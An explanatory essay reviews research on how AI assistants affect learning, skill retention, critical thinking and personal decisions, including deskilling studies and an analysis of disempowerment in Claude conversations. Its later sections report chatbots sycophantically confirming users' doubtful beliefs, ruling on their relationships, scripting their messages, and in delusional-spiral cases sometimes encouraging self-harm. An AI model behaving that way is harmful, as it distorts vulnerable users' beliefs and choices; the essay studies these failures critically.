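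In a trial by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower, but they had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others. They may have learned less because they spent less time on the subject. For students who use ChatGPT to finish sooner, the reduced study time is part of its effect, but students who spent the saved hours studying might learn just as much.

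Larger trials in schools have tested assistants designed for teaching. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some of 6,997 American middle-school students an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. Those with the tutor worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did not learn more overall. Google and Fab AI tested a guided-learning mode in Gemini for eight weeks with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. The students who used it worked in pairs towards goals their teachers set, and their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with students in ordinary lessons. The teachers, the pairing and the software all changed how these lessons worked, so the result doesn't show what a student would gain from using Gemini alone at home.

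The evidence closest to years of ordinary use comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions by American students, from the fifth grade to college, before and after ChatGPT's release. Some problems were text that students could easily paste into a chatbot, while other problems used graphs that were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions that tested what they remembered, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 75% of such questions right, a fall of that size would lower that to about 69%.

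Rismanchian and colleagues did not know which students had used a chatbot. But a general decline in maths would have affected both kinds of problem, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The estimate is also an average that includes students who never copied an answer, so if copying was the cause, those who did copy probably lost more than the average.

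## Loss of existing skills and the "brain rot" claim

Students who copy answers may never learn a skill, and people who learned one years ago can lose it. That loss is one of the fears behind the phrase "brain rot".

Henry David Thoreau wrote of "brain rot" in *Walden* in 1854 to complain that people preferred easy ideas to demanding ones, and compared it to the potato rot that England was then trying to cure. By the time Oxford University Press chose the phrase as its word of the year for 2024, it meant both trivial online material, such as an endless feed of short videos, and the dulled state people felt after too much of it. Both complaints were about what people read and watched. Someone who asks an assistant to check a contract isn't consuming anything trivial, so any risk would be a different one.

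*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) proposes that continuing to train a language model on junk text from the web causes a lasting decline in the model's abilities. The title is easy to misread as a claim about people who use language models, but the hypothesis, even if correct, is not evidence about them.

Applied to AI assistants, "brain rot" mixes up three claims: that skills fade when people stop practising them, that people think less while an assistant is helping, and that using an assistant harms the brain. One of these can be true when the others are false. A woman who drives to work uses her legs less on the way, but she may still be able to walk there, and we wouldn't say the car had injured her.

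### Doctors before and after AI

Skills fade with disuse, but it is less clear how much skilled people lose by working alongside AI. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. Such a system is very different from a chatbot, but the outcome matters because patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are better protected against cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

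*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result surprised Romańczyk, according to Fortune (2025).

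This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people off the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI), and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they had no record of why more than a third of the patients needed a colonoscopy.

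Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation. Centres that do very well for a few months by chance will usually do worse in the next few, and rates did fall furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. But chance alone should have raised the rates at centres where they had been low, and those fell too.

The AI-assisted examinations from the same months don't settle whether the doctors had got worse. Their detection rate was 25.3%, between the unaided rates of 22.4% in those months and 28.4% before the doctors started using AI. The doctors may have got worse, with AI making up only half of the loss, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that, if it is right, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work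 had already suffered from exposure to it.

The drop was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. If the women had kept their old rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. With only 19 doctors, the result may depend on a few of them.

Even if AI did cause the drop, it may reflect a lapse of attention rather than "deskilling". Doctors did nearly half of the examinations after AI arrived without it, so they were hardly out of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. A lapse of attention can harm a patient as much as a lost skill, but it may pass quickly once the doctor stops expecting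 help.

In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after they stopped using it altogether. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the table's figures are best compared within rows.

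| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after starting or stopping AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement came mostly from those who were better at finding polyps doing more of the final examinations. When the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp barely changed (odds ratio 1.03).

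Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 points. The AI had also made no detectable difference to these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the trial lasted well over a year for most of them, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

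A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked adenoma detection for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who were best at the start kept improving. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

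There is very little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That finding is an early warning that later studies have not confirmed, and it concerns a tool that helps doctors see. An assistant that writes a whole letter leaves its user with much less practice than these doctors had.

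### Thinking less with an assistant's help

The evidence that people put less thought into a task when AI helps them is stronger, though much of it is self-reported. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Lee and colleagues published in 2025. Frequent users of generative AI reported less mental effort, and participants described a shift from "doing" tasks to "overseeing" them. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

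Less effort isn't necessarily a loss. An analyst who no longer formats tables by hand will report that her work takes less effort, but she may be using the time she saves to think harder about the data. It would be more worrying if she had stopped checking the figures, but a survey of effort can't easily distinguish between the two cases.

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a study of 666 people in Britain, found that heavier users of AI tools did more cognitive offloading and scored lower on critical thinking. Younger participants relied on AI more and scored lower. Gerlich measured all of these at the same time, and people who dislike hard thinking have the most reason to hand it to AI, so AI use may not have caused the lower scores.

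*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. Those who had it scored lower on a questionnaire about their mental effort, attention, depth of processing and strategic thinking. This supports the claim that the assistant reduced their engagement with the task, at least as they saw it. But the title goes too far, because the study measured how people approached only one piece of writing, and they might have approached the next one as diligently as ever.

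Using AI can also make the work itself less varied. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for helping people reflect on their own offloading, cites a study in which novice designers who used Midjourney, an image generator, produced less varied designs than those who used image search or no aid. The Midjourney users also often copied parts of the AI's pictures. The comparison with image search is useful because both groups had pictures to copy.

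People may prefer help that makes them think less. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment in which users preferred more automated assistance because it was easier, even though it helped their thinking less.

### The MIT brain study

People who say that assistants harm the brain often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab. In the study, 54 people wrote essays while wearing a cap of electrodes. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Each person kept to the same condition for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 switched, with people from the ChatGPT group writing unaided and people from the no-tools group using ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

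The electrodes recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up the brain's faint electrical rhythms through the scalp. The researchers then calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly the signals at two electrodes are linked. They did this separately for slower and faster rhythms, such as theta, alpha and beta. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the study, explained to WBUR (2025) that connectivity shows which areas of the brain communicate and how much. EEG measures this only roughly, because it can't precisely locate activity deep in the brain.

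Brain connectivity was strongest in the no-tools group, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing. In the fourth session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues call the harm they think builds up this way "cognitive debt".

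Composing an essay and working from ChatGPT's text are different tasks, so we should expect brain activity to differ between them. Weaker connectivity isn't damage, and it may not even mean less thinking. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that it could reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. The original study also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections could still have had plenty of brain activity. Stanković and colleagues write that, by this count, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more connections than the no-tools group in the beta range, contrary to the overall pattern.

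A simple explanation for the memory result is that people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write. Search users, who also had outside help, did not quote significantly worse than people with no tools. That doesn't fit the idea that the harm increases steadily as people hand over more of the work. Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers.

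Only the fourth session could show an effect that outlasts the tool, and it is the weakest part of the study. An average of nine people switched in each direction. They wrote about topics they had already covered, and no group returned to a familiar topic without switching, so the effect of the switch can't be separated from the effect of familiarity. People coming from ChatGPT were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the no-tools group had had three sessions to get used to it. Stanković and colleagues also found a contradiction in the reporting. In the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to no tools quoted more accurately than people who switched the other way, but in the discussion they quoted less accurately.

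Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes, which could produce about 50 significant results by chance alone. They report correcting for this, but don't give enough detail for readers to judge how well.

Kosmyna and colleagues have been more careful than many people who cite them. They describe their findings as preliminary on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. In the site's FAQ, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, they ask journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term. To find out, researchers would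 need to randomly assign people to use ChatGPT for months or not at all, examine their brains before and after, and check whether any change came with a loss of ability.

### Calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots

People have handed mental work to machines before, and the results varied with the task. Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003) pooled 54 studies of school mathematics and found that calculators did not hinder students' skill development. When calculators were part of both lessons and tests, students' skills improved. But teachers had built these calculators into their lessons, so the findings may not apply to someone who has used a phone for every sum since leaving school.

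The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when finding their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. The follow-up sample was very small, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS, though heavier users did not seem to have started out with a poorer sense of direction.

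Airline pilots may be the closest comparison, because they are experts who spend most of their time at work supervising a machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

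Assistants mostly take over thinking of that kind, and they cover far more of it than earlier tools did. A calculator does the sum but leaves its user to decide which sum to do, whereas an assistant can do both and write up the answer. This is a reason to expect larger losses from assistants than from calculators, but it is only an analogy, and the size of any losses is unknown.

### Whether losing a skill matters

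Losing a skill often does little harm. Few people can now shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and most are no worse off. If a machine does something better than a person and is always available, keeping up the skill takes time from other things. Insisting that people work without the machine can also hurt others. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI system and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at those that didn't. If a doctor will always have the AI, her patients have little reason to care how well she would do without it.

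Lost skills matter when the AI fails, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have to fail often for the loss to outweigh a real improvement. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, and now find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. Patients are better off on average as long as the AI works more than about 55% of the time, which even an unreliable product does.

The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly over easy and hard cases, but often they aren't. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic at night, after ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots had to take over just when flying by hand was most difficult. They lost control of the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. When failure could be that disastrous, it makes sense to keep practising a skill that is almost never needed. Nadia has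 less reason to practise, because if her assistant is down for an afternoon, her letters to late-paying clients can wait until the morning.

Oversight is a broader reason to keep skills, because noticing when the machine is wrong may take the same ability that goes unused when the machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and the shift from doing to overseeing that Lee and colleagues' participants described would extend it to offices. The Japanese colonoscopy data illustrate how a tool can look better than it is. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in that study found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors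 with trivial growths. This needs checking because the study was not a randomised trial, and only people who know what matters in a colonoscopy would think to check it.

How far this argument applies depends on how people can check the output. People can trust a calculator without being good at long division, and a programmer can test some kinds of code without being able to write them. Nadia can probably still tell whether a letter is polite, even if she can no longer write a polite one herself. She is less able to check the answers to her tax questions, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one. As assistants make fewer mistakes, checking their output will catch fewer errors, but people will also get less practice at spotting the ones that remain.

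Calafiore describes an editorial on the veterans' study which warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that this could hide gaps in their skills until they have to work without it. A hospital can let its senior doctors rely on AI for a long time and see no harm, because they learned without it. Their successors, who will be checking the AI's work in 20 years, won't have those skills to fall back on unless the hospital makes them practise.

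Finally, people value some skills for their own sake. Someone who enjoys cooking doesn't lose interest because a restaurant cooks better. On an objective-list account of wellbeing, losing such a skill makes a person worse off even if nothing else goes wrong. People still don't need to keep every skill. Nadia never enjoyed chasing late payers, and she could reasonably decide to let that skill go, provided she knows she is losing it.

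Sometimes a skill also matters to the person it is used for. *PAUSE* cites a study in which AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more positive, but recipients who suspected that AI had written them trusted the sender less. Nadia's sister would care who had written a letter from her, whereas a late-paying client would care only about what the letter asked for.

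## Handing over personal judgement and decisions

People also hand over judgements about their own lives. Suppose Nadia sends her sister a long birthday message and gets a one-word reply. She asks her assistant what the reply means, and it tells her that her sister is punishing her. She asks whether to phone, and it tells her to put her own peace first. Then she asks what to write back, and sends the assistant's draft unchanged. Nadia asked only for advice, but the assistant decided what her sister meant, what should matter to Nadia and what she should do, with only a one-word reply to go on.

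*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for exchanges like this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors were academics.

### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her toward any of these conditions. They use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

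One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to rank jobs above wildlife when that isn't really her view. Or she might be short of time and let it write her public comment, then submit a comment that misstates her position even though she knows the facts and what she thinks about them.

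This definition excludes much of what people worry about. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to understand her situation or act on her values, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has GPS doesn't qualify. Nadia's original drift away from her sister might not count either, because her assistant told her nothing false. It would count if closeness to her sister was one of her deeper values and her habits had stopped reflecting it.

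A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could disempower the user. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness. The doctor could easily mislead her, but most don't. They rated three forms of potential:

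- **Reality distortion:** the assistant confirms or encourages a doubtful belief. A severe case is telling a user that he is right about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the assistant rule on right and wrong. In a severe case, she trusts only its ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. In a severe case, she does so in many areas of life.

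They also rated four "amplifying factors" they expected to make harm more likely. One was authority projection, or treating the assistant as a superior (some users called it "Master"). The others were attachment to the assistant, difficulty functioning without it, and vulnerability, such as being in the middle of a crisis.

### What the conversations contained

The conversations took place on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form and factor, and summarised what the user and the assistant had done. Software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading the conversations.

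The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary of it. The middle column is the number of flagged conversations divided by 1.5 million.

| Form | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | about 0.5% | None found |
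| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some form, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, the most common subject. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where the amplifying factors were stronger. One of these factors, severe user vulnerability, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they measured for severe reality distortion potential, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

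In the cases of reality distortion, the user often proposed something, usually about what another person was thinking, and Claude agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"). The user then built on that answer. Claude seldom invented facts. In the value judgement cases, it called partners "toxic" or told users to leave them. In the action cases, it often wrote complete messages. Some users asked for romantic texts dozens of times in one conversation, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

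Users mostly asked for these rulings and scripts, and rarely argued with them. Anthropic describes the users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as complying. If so, making assistants less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem, because even a blunt assistant can end up making someone's relationship decisions if they keep asking it to.

The percentages are rough. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test with only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases.

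### The gap between potential and actual harm

The 0.076% is the share of conversations with potential for harm, whether or not anyone was harmed. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. It found them in about 10% of the reality distortion cases and 2% of the action distortion cases. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me".

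Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is likely, but classifier errors could also make the figures too high. If Opus wrongly flagged such signs in 5% of the 7,200 conversations with reality distortion potential, those errors would make up half of the cases it found.

The analysis also treats each conversation separately. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may have asked her mother and a counsellor the same question that week, or she may have asked only Claude, every night for a year. Her transcript could look the same either way. The transcript also can't show what she would have done without Claude, so the study can't measure how much harm assistants cause.

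### Rising rates and high approval

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

A shift towards personal subjects explains at most some of the rise, because rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started giving ratings. The rise could also be a side effect of better models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential, and 300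 of the others are complaints about basic mistakes. If the model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though nobody is relying on Claude any differently.

For all three forms, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when a user seemed to have acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. Asking for ratings later, once people know how things turned out, might therefore reveal that a user regrets sending a text message, but not that she holds a false belief. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

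Approval ratings can influence training, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to pick the best replies. Picking from larger batches barely changed how common disempowering replies were. Users seemed to prefer such replies and the preference model evidently didn't, but training on its scores wouldn't have removed them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the replies was inconsistent.

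### Whether people follow the advice and benefit from it

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed their hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice.

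That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 59.5% of the comparison group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. "Following advice" evidently included some very small things, and people may also have counted steps they already meant to take, such as getting more exercise. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence that advice on personal problems influences people, although it too relies on their own reports. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

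People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in wellbeing. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change something.

The trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up only 0.09% of the model's output. The results therefore suggest that one session of ordinary advice does little lasting good or harm to the average person, but they reveal much less about people who consult an assistant every day.

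### Accepting wrong answers

Relying on an adviser safely depends partly on noticing when the adviser is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on the rest. This group solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong.

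When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the same tempting answers without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points out of 100. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%.

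AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

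Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Chatbots are often right about films, and newer models that the researchers tried got most of these questions right more often than not. The jump in confidence is harder to defend, but trusting the answer may have been a reasonable choice, even though the experiment was designed to make it the wrong one.

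People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but apparently only if they see how its advice turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed four questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, which they had confidently answered correctly, the assistant argued against their answer. The table shows how often it talked them out of the right answer.

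| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. In the top row, feedback helped people avoid being misled by the bad assistant but left them very vulnerable to a good one's first mistake.

People can rarely check whether a personal decision was right. If Nadia believes her assistant's claim that her sister is punishing her, and so doesn't call her, she won't find out what her sister would have said. Her situation belongs in the bottom row, where Jones and colleagues found that people couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

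But people don't accept everything an AI tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people followed an AI's moral advice when it justified the advice badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 600 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed what they did with real money at stake. The researchers hadn't told the AI to argue for either choice, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that take a side.

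### Delusional spirals

In the most severe cases, a user's delusions and a chatbot's agreement seem to reinforce each other over thousands of messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. About half had discussed pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel. One wrote as a prophet and tried to found a church. Another believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

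More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so these cases can't show how common such spirals are. It is also unclear whether the chatbots started the delusions or worsened ones that were already developing. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still behave in some of the same ways when tested on conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals.

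### Agents that act for the user

A chatbot user has to copy the draft and send it herself, which gives her a last chance to notice that it doesn't sound like her. Some assistants now act as agents that send messages and buy things themselves. Sharma and colleagues include actions taken on a person's behalf in their definition of disempowerment, so an agent could disempower a user by doing something she wouldn't have chosen, even if she never reads what it did.

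The consequences will often be trivial. If an agent buys the wrong washing powder, its user can live with it for a month. But suppose Nadia tells her agent to send her sister flowers every birthday. The flowers arrive on time and her sister is pleased, so arguably nothing has gone wrong. However, remembering the date was one of the few times Nadia still thought about her sister, and she no longer needs to remember it.

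An agent can ask for approval before it acts, but this helps only if people consider the request. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people were about as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when they had asked for it. People may respond similarly to a finished email with an "approve" button, though the experiment didn't test this. Regret could also be harder for researchers to detect, since a user who never saw a message the agent sent has little reason to return to the chat and complain about it.

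### When deferring is a sensible choice

People have always let others decide things for them. Patients take their doctor's word, and a tired couple may be glad of a set menu. Someone who chooses a good adviser and follows the advice is using their own judgement about whom to trust, and may get closer to what they want than by deciding alone. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself.

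On questions with right answers, an adviser can be useful even if it is often wrong. With Shaw and Nave's chatbot, people gained about 25 points when it was right and lost about 14 when it was wrong, so it would have helped them overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time. For personal problems, the fair comparison is with the advice people would otherwise get. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI's advice on wellbeing above the most popular replies on Reddit.

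Even heavy reliance can be reasonable. Sharma and colleagues describe asking Claude "should I shower or eat first" as a sign of severe dependency. But someone whose illness makes it hard to plan a morning may need an answer to get out of the house, and she may value getting out more than deciding for herself.

This defence is weaker when the question is about values. Nadia needs only the right date when she asks the assistant about a tax deadline. But if she forgives her sister only because the assistant told her to, she may have done the right thing without understanding why, and may not know what to do the next time they quarrel.

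Deferring is also safer when a person can reverse the decision. If she dislikes the meals her assistant plans, she can go back to planning them next week, but she may not get her job back if she resigns on its advice. Yet Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people were less likely to follow high-stakes advice. They had a language model score how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people said they had followed the high-stakes advice.

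## How to measure long-term effects

No single number can capture how Nadia's year went. A long-term study has to combine several measures, and each of them misses something.

### Wellbeing and loneliness scales

The WHO-5, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization, has five questions about how often in the past two weeks a person felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested and found daily life interesting. People answer each question from 0 to 5, and researchers multiply the total by 4 to get a score out of 100. If Nadia answered 3 to everything in January, she scored 60. By December she has cleared her tax debt, so suppose she answers 5 for sleep, 4 for cheerfulness and calm, and still 3 for the other two. Her score is now 76, which makes the year look like a clear success.

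The full UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often people feel that they lack companionship. It would detect Nadia's loss only if she felt it, and people who get used to less company may stop reporting loneliness. Researchers can check for this by having everyone rate the same description of an invented person's social life at the start and end of the study. If people call that person lonely in January and sociable in December, their standard has changed, and they may have lost company even if their own loneliness scores stayed the same.

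Besides asking people how they feel, it helps to count their social contacts. Phang and colleagues paired their loneliness questions with a scale that James Lubben published in 1988, originally for older people, which asks about contact with family and friends. A count would show that Nadia and her sister had stopped talking, but not whether their calls had been worth having. Someone whose brother called ten times to ask for money would appear to have a rich social life.

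### Dependence scales

Questions about dependence are harder to write, because the same answer can describe a problem or a useful habit. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by combining answers about whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice, and used information it had provided. People assigned to personal topics scored 8.6 points higher out of 100 than people assigned to policy debates, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But a conversation about a bad back usually gives someone more advice to act on than a debate about UK policy does, so part of the gap may reflect usable advice rather than dependence. Reporting the three answers separately would make this easier to see.

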